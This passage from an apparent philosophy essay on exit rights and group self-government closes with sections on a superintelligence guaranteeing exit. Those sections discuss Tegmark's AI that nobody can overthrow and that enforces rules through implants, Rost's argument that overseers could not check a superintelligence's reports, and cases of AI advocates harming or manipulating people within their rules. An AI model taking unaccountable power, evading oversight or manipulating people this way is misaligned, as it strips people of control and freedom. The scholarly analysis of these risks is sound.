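This gives a group some reason to refuse a departing member a piece of its land, even if it owes her something. Paying her in money, as a court might have ordered in *Hofer*, would keep the territory whole, but if enough members left, the group could have to sell land to pay them.

### People who want to stay or come back

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, married a man from outside the tribe. Under the tribe's rules, the children of men who married outsiders could be members, but the children of women who did so could not. The tribe therefore refused to admit her daughter Audrey. Mother and daughter sued, and the United States Supreme Court ruled against them in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978).

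Congress had required tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws, but the court held that Congress had not allowed anyone to enforce this by suing a tribe in federal court. The only remedy Congress had expressly provided was habeas corpus, which lets a federal judge free someone whom a tribe is unlawfully detaining but does not let the judge make a tribe accept someone as a member.

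Audrey Martinez needed help staying, since nobody was stopping her from leaving. The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposes that a tribe should keep control of its membership but owe someone in Audrey's position educational or other loans. Spinner-Halev answers that this would give her some money but leave the discrimination in place. She would still have to live elsewhere or, if the tribe allowed it, stay as a non-member.

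Sandra Lovelace, who was born a Maliseet Indian and grew up on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, had left the reserve and wanted to return. When she married a non-Indian man in 1970, Canada's Indian Act took away her Indian status and with it her right to live on the reserve. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status. After her marriage ended, she complained to the UN Human Rights Committee.

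In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of minorities to enjoy their culture with other members of their group. Lovelace was free to live almost anywhere in Canada, but the Committee observed that her group had no such community outside the reserve. Canada changed the law in 1985.

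The two women faced similar rules, but Santa Clara had made its own, while the Canadian Parliament had made the one that excluded Lovelace. The Committee could therefore tell Canada to respect her right without overruling a decision of her people. If a court had ordered the pueblo to admit Audrey Martinez, it would have been deciding who the pueblo's members were, a decision close to the core of self-government.

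Exit can't settle this conflict. Audrey would gain nothing she wants by leaving, and the pueblo doesn't need protection from her departure. A guarantee of somewhere to live would have kept both women from becoming homeless, but they were asking for a place in a particular community, and nobody outside it could provide a substitute.

### Reform by an oppressor

Spinner-Halev would let the pueblo keep its rule, although he agrees that it is unjust. He thinks critics of such rules tend to ask which rights women should have without asking who will enforce them. He calls a group oppressed when its members suffer violations of their individual rights, severely reduced economic opportunities or considerable discrimination because they belong to it. A state that has treated a group this way for generations can't suddenly announce that it will reform the group for its own good. Even if the reform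 is just, outsiders are again forcing a change on the group.

Spinner-Halev's other reason is that such reforms often fail. In the 1980s, India's Supreme Court ruled that a divorced Muslim woman, Shah Bano, was entitled to support from her former husband until she remarried. He had argued that Muslim law required only three months of support. Some Muslim women's organisations welcomed the judgment, but many Muslims saw it as an attempt by a Hindu majority to absorb them. After large protests, Parliament passed a law to reverse it. Egypt's mostly Muslim legislature later required men to support their former wives and met little protest. The comparison fits Spinner-Halev's argument, but it doesn't prove that the reformer's identity made the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

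He thinks outsiders may intervene when a group grossly violates what he calls basic rights, meaning physical security and subsistence, however badly those outsiders have treated the group in the past. For less serious wrongs, he relies partly on members' ability to leave. A woman can leave a tribe without a visa or a plane ticket, and because a larger society surrounds her, she already knows something of how other people live. He thinks this gives her minimal but important autonomy, and that a tribe tempted to harm its members might hold back for fear of losing them.

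Exit helps Muslims in India and Israel much less, because family law follows them wherever they live in the country. Spinner-Halev proposes giving them more say in that law. The state would let each community decide its own family law, provided representatives accountable to all its members made the decision instead of a few male clerics. The state would also educate and train women so they could press for change. A community might still vote to keep its old rules, and he accepts that this would sacrifice some women's freedom.

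His argument explains why the United States was badly placed to correct the Santa Clara rule, but it leaves Audrey Martinez to suffer for what the United States had done to her mother's people. It also seems to make a group's authority depend on continuing oppression, or at least on good reason to distrust the state. Patten notices a similar implication in the view that indigenous self-government is only a remedy for exclusion. On that view, if a state came to treat indigenous people as full equals, their right to govern themselves would be open to reconsideration, a conclusion indigenous peoples generally reject.

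The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which is not a binding treaty, attaches no such condition. It recognises indigenous peoples' rights to self-determination and to the lands they have traditionally owned or occupied, and calls on states to respect their systems of land tenure. A policy like allotment would violate it. Article 33 lets indigenous peoples determine their own membership according to their customs and traditions, while Article 44 guarantees the declaration's rights equally to men and women. The Santa Clara rule could be defended under Article 33 but would be hard to reconcile with Article 44, and the declaration does not appoint anyone to resolve the conflict.

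## Decisions that leaving cannot settle

Leaving could not help Audrey Martinez, who wanted a place in one particular community. Nor does it help someone with no such attachment if what she objects to is the same wherever she goes. Even if a guarantor gave every leaver schooling, money and transport, people would still have to make some decisions together.

### Five communities and one atmosphere

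In a world of five communities, each with its own laws, a woman who disliked her community's schools could move to another community with different ones. But if she thought its power stations emitted too much carbon dioxide, she would live under the same concentration wherever she moved, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. A house on higher ground might protect her from some floods, but she couldn't avoid the warming itself. Even if everyone who agreed with her gathered in one community and shut down its power stations, the other four could go on emitting.

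Tiebout avoided this problem by assuming that one town's services don't affect its neighbours. Without that assumption, the five communities have to negotiate. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a community 3 and saves each of the five 1 in damage. A community that cuts alone pays 3 to save itself 1. If all five cut, each pays 3 and saves 5, so they all gain 2. But if only four cut, the fifth saves 4 and pays nothing, so it does better by staying out. Every community has the same reason to leave a treaty that it may leave at will. The others might prevent this by threatening to stop trading with any community that left, but they would then be imposing a decision on a community that rejected it.

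The communities may also disagree about the aim. If one lies in the far north and its farmers would welcome longer summers, every cut in emissions leaves it worse off. All five have to live with the same climate policy, and if they do nothing, the heaviest emitters in effect decide for everyone.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on how algorithms govern people's dealings online, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers when ease of exit can justify power. He argues that individual consent is not enough when it significantly affects other people, or when a matter calls for collective support. Staying under a ruler counts as accepting its authority only if a person has a reasonable alternative. The woman who stays in her community has therefore not accepted its emissions, since she would breathe the same air anywhere else. Lazar adds that people are not collectively self-determining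 if another party alone sets the terms on which they live together. The residents of the five communities therefore need a say in climate policy, because leaving gives them no influence over it.

The communities can set most laws separately, including those on schools, taxes and marriage. They may have to share only a few decisions, but these include some of the most important.

### Who has to make room

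Someone who leaves also needs somewhere to live. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) propose replacing nation states with communities that people could join online, so that a member could change communities without moving house. These communities would keep their rules and records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly so that nobody can secretly alter it.

Hope and Ludlow recall that the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, was stateless until she became an American citizen in 1951. Arendt wrote of a "right to have rights" because she thought rights meant little to someone who belonged to no organised community. Hope and Ludlow conclude that if communities may expel people, everyone must have somewhere to go immediately. An online community could quickly give a refugee fellow members and a vote, but it could not house her, and whoever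 controlled the land where she slept could still remove her from it.

Hope and Ludlow don't think a person should be able to join any community she likes, because people from a majority culture might join a minority's community to undermine it. They suggest that communities based on culture may exclude outsiders but those based on economic opportunity must stay open. A Lakota, for example, could belong to a Lakota community and to a separate economic one. They doubt that this rule would need enforcing, because they find it hard to imagine an economic community flourishing if it turned people away. Holbo's imaginary boycott suggests otherwise, because an association that includes most of a town's employers can refuse to hire one family with little harm to itself. Hope and Ludlow also concede that a community organised around European culture would inevitably be organised around wealth and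 power, so somebody would have to decide whether it could exclude outsiders.

Hope and Ludlow leave open who should pay for an exile's fresh start: the community that expelled her, the one that admits her, or the others. The communities might disagree. Suppose two of the five are cities of 100,000 people and three are farming settlements of 10,000, and 4,000 people leave one city but none of the other communities wants them.

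| How the other four share 4,000 leavers | The other city takes | Each settlement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to population | About 3,080 | About 310 |
| In proportion to spare land | Perhaps very few | Perhaps more than 1,000 |

If the shares were equal, each settlement would grow by a tenth, which might be enough to change how it votes. The settlements will therefore want shares based on population, while the city will prefer land area. The leavers can't resolve the dispute by moving again, because every place they might go is a party to it.

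They could instead found a sixth community, but one of the existing five would have to give up land for it. The same would be true if the guarantor wanted a territory of its own that admitted everyone, as UniGov's capital does. Somebody also has to decide how many communities there should be. According to *Multidimensional free-mobility equilibrium* (2018), an economics paper that revisits Tiebout's model, free movement can, under certain conditions, distribute people efficiently among a given number of communities, but that number may not be the best one. To settle the number, the model would need either a way for communities to open and close or some kind of collective decision. Otherwise, according to the paper, people may split into too many communities, leaving each with fewer households to share fixed costs like that of the flood wall.

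### The terms of leaving

A right to leave also needs rules about who may use it and what they owe. Nozick raised several such questions without answering them, including what should happen when a community has paid for someone's education on the understanding that he would use his skills there, or when a person leaves to escape punishment for an offence.

Suppose a village pays 300 to train a nurse, who agrees to work there for ten years but wants to leave after four. She might owe nothing, or 180 for the six years she hasn't worked, or the full 300. If nurses owe nothing, villages may stop paying for their training. If she owes 300 and has no savings, she may be unable to leave. Villages can't each be left to set their own rule, because a village that wanted to keep its members could charge them 10,000 for their upbringing.

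Nozick thought people could protect themselves by contract. Before joining a community, they could insist on compensation if it later changed in ways they disliked, and use the money to leave. This helps adults who can bargain before they enter. But Hope and Ludlow point out that some people are born into their communities or join under duress. They describe a member who has paid into her community's retirement scheme all her life, and another whose savings are in a currency that may be worthless elsewhere. Neither could leave without heavy losses unless a rule from outside the community protected her.

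The communities also need a common rule on age. If one lets people leave at fourteen and another at twenty-five, a sixteen-year-old girl in the stricter community gains nothing from the other's rule, because she would have to leave home before it applied to her. Hope and Ludlow ask whether a community may stop a seventeen-year-old from leaving, and whether emotional health could be a reason to hold an adult. They mention the singer Britney Spears, who from 2008 to 2021 lived under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement for people whom a court considers unable to look after themselves or their money. They think open records would lead to better decisions, but they leave those decisions to each community. That seems to give communities too much discretion, because one could treat the wish to leave as proof that a person was unfit to decide.

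If the guarantor sets one rule on age, debt and coercion for all five communities, nobody can escape it by moving. Suppose everyone in the three settlements wants the minimum age for leaving home to be twenty-one and everyone in the two cities wants sixteen. Twenty-one wins by three to two if each community has one vote, but sixteen wins by 200,000 to 30,000 if each person has one. Somebody has to choose between these methods before the vote, so the boundary problem returns at the level of the whole society. The settlements could also object that outsiders should not decide when their children grow up, which is the argument the region used against the state. The children, whom the rule affects most, probably have no vote under either method.

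People might avoid a single rule if each person could choose among several guarantors, much as Lester imagined several legal systems protecting the same liberty. But the household's guarantor might consider the daughter too young to leave, while the one she has chosen considers her old enough. Somebody would then have to decide which guarantor had authority over her.

### Promising never to leave

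The guarantor must also decide whether people may give up the right to leave. Suppose twelve women start a convent and vow to stay for life. One of them, who joined at twenty, has lost her faith at forty-five and wants to go. If the guarantor enforces her vow, any community can stop its members from leaving by requiring the same vow. Christiantopia could require it of every member on her eighteenth birthday, and she would lose the right to leave as soon as she became an adult. But if the guarantor doesn't enforce it, the women can't be certain that anyone will stay to nurse the last of them in old age.

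John Stuart Mill discussed an extreme version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill's usual reason for not interfering with people's voluntary choices was respect for their liberty. He took a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chose was desirable to him, or at least endurable. But someone who sells himself gives up all his later liberty in a single act. After that, the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that the life suits him, because he cannot leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

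The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty for this view. If a person can autonomously choose voluntary euthanasia, which ends all her future choices, it is unclear why she can't autonomously choose slavery. One answer is that euthanasia leaves nobody to hold against her will, whereas authorities who enforce a slavery contract must return someone to her owner even though she is asking to leave.

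Nozick would nevertheless allow such contracts, because he thought people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may impose on them. He would also let people bind themselves never to make one. He recognised that if everyone contracted out of his framework, it would stop operating until the next generation came of age. But these children would have grown up among people who could not leave, and somebody outside their communities would have to make sure they knew that they themselves could leave.

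Hope and Ludlow let people give up a great deal, but not the means of changing their minds. A community may renounce music, for example, but its members must be able to find out what music is. Even a voluntary slave would keep the right to a basic education, to learn about other communities and to visit them online. He might also have to post a deposit large enough to let him start again elsewhere. Hope and Ludlow accept that these requirements rule out pure voluntary slavery. They also accept the harm to communities, writing that "the right to exit trumps community integrity."

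Hope and Ludlow think nobody could give a neutral account of the outside world, so they would let a community describe it as depraved as long as members could look for themselves. This is less intrusive than UniGov's lessons, but it gives less help to a child who has learned that looking is a sin. They also describe someone who takes a pill to steel herself against learning about other ways of life. They don't resolve the case, but they worry that people may become prisoners of their own past decisions.

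Under Hope and Ludlow's rule, the woman could leave the convent at forty-five, and the convent would have to make sure she had the means to do so. The rule would limit lasting commitments but not rule them out. The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt held that promises of personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to. Mill thought the question was more complicated. Someone who encourages another person to rely on a promise takes on obligations to that person, and a couple also have obligations to their children. In Mill's view, these obligations should make little difference to a person's legal freedom to leave but a great difference to whether leaving is morally right.

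The woman may therefore leave, and the others may blame her for it. A convent could last on these terms, as many marriages do in countries that allow divorce. But its founders could not have a promise that somebody would enforce by bringing her back. That is a real loss for people who want to rule out changing their minds, but losing the right to leave would be a greater one. The guarantor would also have to watch for promises of money. Mill suggested that contracts about money might be the only ones that people should never be free to withdraw from, so a convent that could not hold a member to her vow might instead have her promise to pay more than she could ever earn.

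### Earlier and later selves

At forty-five, the woman may object that a girl she hardly recognises decided the rest of her life. Her case resembles a conflict that the economist Thomas Schelling defines in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*. A person knows that she will later choose differently from how she would choose now, and she would make the final decision now if she could. Schelling's examples include panicking, stage fright and spending binges.

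People can deal with such conflicts by binding themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without going to them. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited* of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster explains that people may remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. A convent could do all four with a locked gate, the loss of a home, a long notice period and a ban on newspapers. Hope and Ludlow would forbid the lock and the ban, and would limit how much a departing member could lose.

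Many writers have described constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself against its own unwise decisions. Elster became more sceptical of this view after the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that in politics people try only to bind others, never themselves. He thinks Seip's remark is too stark but closer to the truth, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. The convent's founders bind themselves, but their rule will also bind women who join a century later. If the woman has changed enough since she was twenty, her vow may look more like a rule somebody else made for her.

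Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives this thought a philosophical basis by comparing a person's survival to a nation's. A nation survives through continuity in such things as its people and political system. After an upheaval like the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the same nation survives, and once we know what changed, there is nothing more to find out. On Parfit's Complex View, a person's identity also consists in continuities, mainly of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. After a great change in character or convictions, we might speak of a later self.

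Parfit argues that this view supports, but does not prove, the claim that old promises don't bind a person who has greatly changed. I can't make a promise that binds somebody else, and a distant later self is in some ways like somebody else. The regress of scale then continues below the individual. The region denied that the state could decide for it, the daughter denied that her household could decide for her, and now the woman denies that her twenty-year-old self could. At fifty, she might say the same about herself at forty-five.

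But one of Parfit's examples favours the earlier self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century wants to give the peasants the vast estates he expects to inherit. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does ask, and she may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who no longer exists. By the same reasoning, a convent could lock in a nun who wants to leave, out of loyalty to the devout girl she was at twenty. The cases differ because the Russian gives away land and remains free to go where he likes.

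The idea of successive selves therefore adds claimants without showing whose claim should prevail. A rule that always favored the earlier self would stop people from correcting mistakes they made in youth, and the opposite rule would let them break any promise they no longer wanted to keep.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued, in reply to Parfit's later work on identity, that a person has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent, whatever the metaphysics. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She observes that a person has to act and has only one body to act with. If the two halves of her brain sent contradictory orders to her limbs, she could do nothing effective until the conflict was resolved. A person also needs this unity over time, because careers, friendships and plans take years.

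A person's earlier and later selves have no separate lives to govern. This is a better reason to stop the regress at the individual than the claim that a person is the smallest possible group. A region and a state can both continue after they separate, and so can a daughter and her household, but the woman can't leave her twenty-year-old self behind in the convent.

Korsgaard compares a person to a state rather than a nation, because a state has a way of resolving conflicts and planning for the future. The comparison also helps with the vow. A state may repeal its own laws, but it still owes its debts after a change of government. Similarly, the woman can't disown her vow as somebody else's, and she may still owe something to those who relied on it. But she is also the one who must decide what to do now, and the guarantor can't claim to be protecting someone else by holding her to the vow.

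Korsgaard extends this reasoning to groups, which she thinks can also be agents. She thinks people who share a territory have an imperative need to form a unified state, though the parts of one person have an even more imperative need to act together. Five communities that share an atmosphere are partly in the same position as people who share a territory. They can keep separate schools and marriage laws, but they need some way to act together on the climate.

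## A superintelligence that guarantees exit

Guaranteeing everyone's exit would take an enormous amount of work. Alexander's UniGov needs a teacher on every island and investigators who can tell a threat from a family quarrel. Several writers assign this kind of work to AI systems, which could in principle attend to billions of people at once. Their designs differ in how much the AI controls and in who decided to give it that control.

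### Sectors, private utopias and a world federation

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a "benevolent dictator" scenario as one of a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. A single superintelligence governs the Earth and divides it into sectors where people can live among others like themselves. There are sectors for learning, art, parties and wildlife, several for different religions, and one where people grow their own food without risk of famine. Hypersonic transport makes moving quick, and the AI meets everyone's material needs, so nobody has to stay for a job.

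Universal rules ban harming people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector can add local rules, and anyone who breaks one may choose between the prescribed punishment and permanent banishment. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality. They can go to jail or leave, but if they leave they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI teaches every child in every sector that they are free to move.

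The AI carries out all punishments itself, through a bracelet or implant that can monitor, sedate or kill the wearer. The AI's makers gave it the goal of a flourishing human society and then gave up control. Tegmark imagines that most residents approve. Some would like more say over their society but keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) separates people much further. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind", and a person's extrapolated volition is roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. An AI advocate works this out for each person and builds a utopia to match. People may pool their resources and live together, but each starts with a world of her own. Tiebout dismissed a similar idea, a town for every resident, as trite.

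A few rules apply everywhere in ELYSIUM. Nobody may inflict unwanted torture or use a utopia as a weapon, and an advocate may create a new mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent to existing. Other AI systems check for aggression. Roko suggests the rules could come from an AI-assisted negotiation when ELYSIUM is set up.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revises Nozick's framework for a world with AI at least as capable as people. It describes such a world by its cultural integrity and its permeability. Cultural integrity is how well communities keep their ways of life as newcomers arrive and new generations grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross between communities. Combining high and low values of each gives four possible futures.

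| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures stay distinct** | Closed communities trap their members | Many cultures last, and people move among them |
| **Cultures fade** | Communities stagnate and cannot start new ones | One culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye hopes for lasting cultures with open borders. He thinks today's world is closer to the trapped communities, since states restrict immigration and own nearly all the land where anyone might found a new society. He wants states to agree to form a democratic world federation that would protect exit and entry. AI representatives would argue for each culture in a kind of parliament. If a regime stopped its members from leaving, the federation might intervene without violence to dismantle it.

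The philosopher William MacAskill proposes viatopia, an intermediate society that is well placed to reach an excellent future but leaves the final form of society open. It would keep many options available and help people reflect on what they value. A right of exit fits this aim because it lets people try different ways of life, but a guarantor that nobody could ever alter could stop them from adopting a better arrangement they think of later.

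| Design | Who may leave | Who enforces exit | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's sectors | Anyone outside the prison sector | One superintelligence | Its makers at first, then the AI |
| Roko's ELYSIUM | People start apart and may choose to live together | AI systems that check for aggression | Possibly a negotiation at the start |
| Ramsahoye's federation | Anyone, including groups that want to found a community | The federation | Member states, with AI representatives for cultures |
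| MacAskill's viatopia | Left open | Left open | Left open |

### What it could provide

A superintelligence could bring the burden of moving (*c* above) close to zero. It could give the farmer's daughter transport, an income and a home, and teach her a trade after she arrived. It could also get a truthful message to Meliha, who stays with her husband because she thinks every community treats women as hers does.

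A superintelligence might even create land. It could help engineers build on the seabed or in orbit, and virtual land would be cheaper. The region and the town could each have a virtual copy of the same valley and govern it as they liked. A reader told Roko that nobody would want a utopia "constrained by the laws of physics", and Roko answered, "Well. Maybe." Many people would presumably still want the physical valley where their parents are buried. Virtual communities would also have to agree on how to share the computers and electricity they run on.

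A superintelligence could detect coercion more easily than any police force can. If it monitored every home, it could notice a locked bedroom door within seconds and privately ask the girl behind it whether she wanted to leave. But it would also be listening to a family that had moved to a remote valley to escape the modern world. It could instead give everyone a device that worked only when they called for help. This would protect the daughter, who knows what she wants, but do little for Meliha, who doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

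Other things are beyond the guarantor's power. When the daughter leaves, her mother stays on the farm, and the guarantor can't make the mother answer the phone. The same reader thought people would prefer custom-made companions to the humans they live among now. The guarantor could make a companion who looked like the mother and approved of the daughter's choice, but the daughter would know that her actual mother didn't approve of it.

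The superintelligence also can't guarantee that the community someone wants to join will welcome her. It could run a territory that admitted everyone, or order a congregation to admit a newcomer, but people who accept a member under orders may never speak to her. Some practices also require a minimum number of people. An Orthodox Jewish congregation, for example, needs ten adult men for certain prayers. If it has eleven and two leave, the other nine can't hold those prayers on their own. The superintelligence could offer to fly in visitors or help the nine move to a larger congregation, but it couldn't fill the gap with a robot, which wouldn't count toward the ten.

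### Staying as a substitute for recognition

In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada avoided saying who was a people. A superintelligence that guaranteed exit could perhaps avoid the question permanently, which is the best reason to think that it would dissolve the regress of scale. Whether a group is a people matters because recognition places individuals under the group's authority, whether or not they accept it. If each of them could leave tomorrow, at no expense and for somewhere decent, the superintelligence would not need to rank the region, the town and the household. A nation, a monastery and a village of chess players would all have the same standing. Their members would in effect consent to them each day by staying, and any member could withdraw that consent by leaving.

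This has advantages over the stopping points that philosophers have proposed. Nobody has to judge whether a culture is broad enough to satisfy Margalit and Raz, or whether an injustice is grave enough to satisfy Buchanan. Political leaders gain nothing by describing their followers as a people, which Kukathas thought recognition encouraged them to do. The argument also doesn't depend on treating a person as a very small group. Free exit need not destroy collective self-rule, because a community can still impose decisions that some members dislike, as long as those members value the community enough to stay.

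But the guarantor has to know which group a person belongs to before it can count her staying as acceptance. Suppose a woman in the town voted against the region's independence and still lives in her old house. If the guarantor counts her as a member of the region because her house is there, it has already awarded the land to the region. If it counts her as a member of the old state until she moves, it has awarded the land to the state. In either case, she may be staying only because she likes the house. Continued membership can show that people accept a community they moved to join, as they would on Alexander's empty islands, but it can't settle who governs a place where people already live.

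A group could also make itself unanimous by expelling everyone who disagreed. Tegmark's sectors may banish people who break local rules, and after enough banishments everyone left might approve of every rule. The Hutterite colony in *Hofer* would have looked more united after it expelled the men who had changed their beliefs. The guarantor would therefore have to decide when a group may expel someone, and thus who is entitled to membership.

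Perfect information wouldn't settle what counts as coercion either. Suppose an elder tells a young man that he will go to hell if he leaves. The superintelligence might establish that the elder sincerely believes this, that he said it to keep the young man at home, and that the young man would otherwise have left. People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about whether the young man was free to leave. The elder would say that he had given a warning, like a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking. The superintelligence would have to either treat the warning as coercion and suppress a religious doctrine, or accept as a free member someone who stays because he is terrified.

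The guarantor would also influence what people wanted. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people's preferences form partly through their dealings with AI systems, so a system that satisfies those preferences may also shape the people it serves. If a superintelligence taught every child about the alternatives and then counted how many stayed, the count would partly measure the effects of its own teaching.

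The argument therefore works best for new communities of adults. There the guarantor doesn't have to decide which groups count as peoples, though it still needs a theory of coercion and a rule on expulsion. In the dispute between the region and the town, it would have to choose a border, as any court would, and the losers could leave only by giving up the place they were arguing about.

### Nobody can leave the guarantor

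Everyone in Tegmark's scenario may leave a sector, but nobody may leave the AI's authority or build a rival superintelligence. Defenders of the scenario could reply that an AI limited to protecting exit would impose very little on anyone. A person who gave up its protection would mainly be allowing other people to stop her from leaving.

That may be a good answer to a hermit, but it is a weaker one to forty families who want to settle a valley that the guarantor has promised never to enter. They may distrust it, or think no machine should stand between parents and children. The guarantor could let the adults go, but their children would then grow up without any protected right to leave. Distance might also put families beyond the guarantor's reach. Ramsahoye notes that settlements around different stars could be too far apart to interfere with one another, and that their local customs might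 then last for thousands of years. If the founders travelled far enough, their grandchildren would have no guaranteed right to leave.

A deeper objection comes from republican political theory. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) recounts Pettit's image of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. A town under a superintelligent guarantor would be in a similar position. Its council could meet, vote and raise taxes for a century, but only because the guarantor allowed it to.

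*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, uses Pettit's term "antipower" for people's power over those who govern them. The daughter's threat to leave gives her some antipower against the town, which may need her work and taxes. Neither she nor the town has any against a guarantor that needs nothing from them.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) concludes that even a kind superintelligence would make people unfree. He considers the objection that it could ask people what they want and then do it. He answers that listening isn't enough, because a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow therefore thinks that a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research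 that might create one.

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist, since God would be more powerful than any AI and impossible to remove. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had described. The comparison with God is awkward for religious republicans, but it doesn't reassure ordinary citizens about who writes the rules, because a company or a government would build the guarantor and might keep a way to change its instructions.

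Sparrow seems right about what people would lose, but how much they would lose depends on who has power over them now. Meliha's husband already makes almost all her decisions, and she can't overthrow him either. If a guarantor ended his power over her and then left her alone, she would probably be freer than before, even on Pettit's account, because the guarantor would interfere in far less of her life. The town council has no such master now, so the guarantor would only add one.

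Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether legal limits would help. He imagines a superintelligent authority with one defined task, which human institutions must regularly reauthorise and may suspend or dissolve. He assumes that it tries to do its job, but finds that it still has structural failures on four of his six tests. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these, by keeping its powers from spreading and by containing the damage if it breaks down. The other two are that citizens could not follow its reasons and that it would dominate them, and he sees no institutional remedy for either.

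He also argues that the usual checks on an institution would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Every check on a superintelligence depends on overseers who can judge its work for themselves. Suppose the guarantor reports that 10,000 people asked to leave their communities last year and that it moved 9,990 of them. That record would be terrible if another 50,000 had wanted to leave but been unable to ask, and only the guarantor could know whether they had.

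### Harm within the rules

Even a guarantor that enforced its rules perfectly might not keep people safe. Thomas Cederborg argued this in the discussion that followed Roko's essay, using a story about two men, Bob and Steve.

Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate looks for a way to punish him. The rules forbid it to torture anyone or create a mind that doesn't consent. It therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but the causes lie within his own mind, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself, and the advocate can make as many copies as it likes.

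Leaving can't help Steve, who was never in Bob's utopia. Roko pointed to the class that UniGov gives every child, but OldSteve could take the whole class and still believe he had to stay.

Roko replied that the AI systems enforcing the rules don't have to be weaker than the advocates. Cederborg answered that he had already assumed perfect enforcement and that Bob's advocate had broken no rule. Roko then proposed a "cosmic block", which would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve existed. Cederborg thought this would require deleting Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. Even then, he thought, a clever advocate might infer Steve's existence from his effects on other people.

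Roko also suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed, which should make such attacks rare. Cederborg showed that people who need few resources could still find them worthwhile. Suppose everyone has one unit of resources, and ten people with simple tastes dislike nine others. The ten can give up nine units to destroy all that the nine have, and live on the one unit left. On the same terms, 55 percent of the population could wipe out the other 45 percent and still have a tenth of the original total. Roko wanted to ban such threats, but Cederborg pointed out that some people might carry out the attack without threatening anyone, because they preferred the result.

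Cederborg suggests giving each person influence over which preferences about her any powerful AI adopts. Steve could then object before Bob's advocate adopted the aim of punishing him. Roko thought this would cause more conflict than giving people separate places to control. Cederborg's suggestion would be hard to apply to parents, who have strong preferences about their children and might want an AI to act on those preferences.

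The OldSteve case is strange, and it depends on advocates that take on their owners' grudges. A guarantor without such loyalties would avoid that danger, but the general problem could still arise wherever communities had capable AI systems of their own. If the rules forbade Christiantopia to threaten the couple's daughter or lock her in, its AI could still predict that she would ask to leave at eighteen, and arrange for her to meet, at seventeen, the one person in the city she would stay for. Nobody would have deceived or threatened her. A rule against all introductions would be absurd, and enforcing a rule against only those made for this purpose would require the guarantor to work out the intentions of another very capable system.

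### Shields that also lock people in

Communities may also need protection from outside persuasion. Ramsahoye fears that AI propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses could let one culture absorb all the others. A small community could defend itself by closing its borders and filtering what its members see. But the same defences would also trap members, suppress dissent and stop people learning from other ways of life. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's essay, calls this the symmetry problem. A central authority might impose these defences, or each community might adopt them because its neighbours' cultures were spreading.

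Suppose 3,000 people in a valley speak a language found nowhere else. Entertainment personalized for each child begins to arrive from outside, in a language spoken by a billion people, and within ten years the children have stopped using their own language. The community could block the entertainment, but a filter strong enough to do so could also block a letter from a woman who left and is happy in the capital.

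Aggarwal thinks any solution would be a selective shield, and that nobody yet knows whether one is possible. An AI could examine every message, which no human censor could do, and might stop a campaign aimed at thousands of children while letting a single letter through. It would still have to decide what to do if the woman wrote to every teenager in the valley, because her letters would be both true and a campaign.

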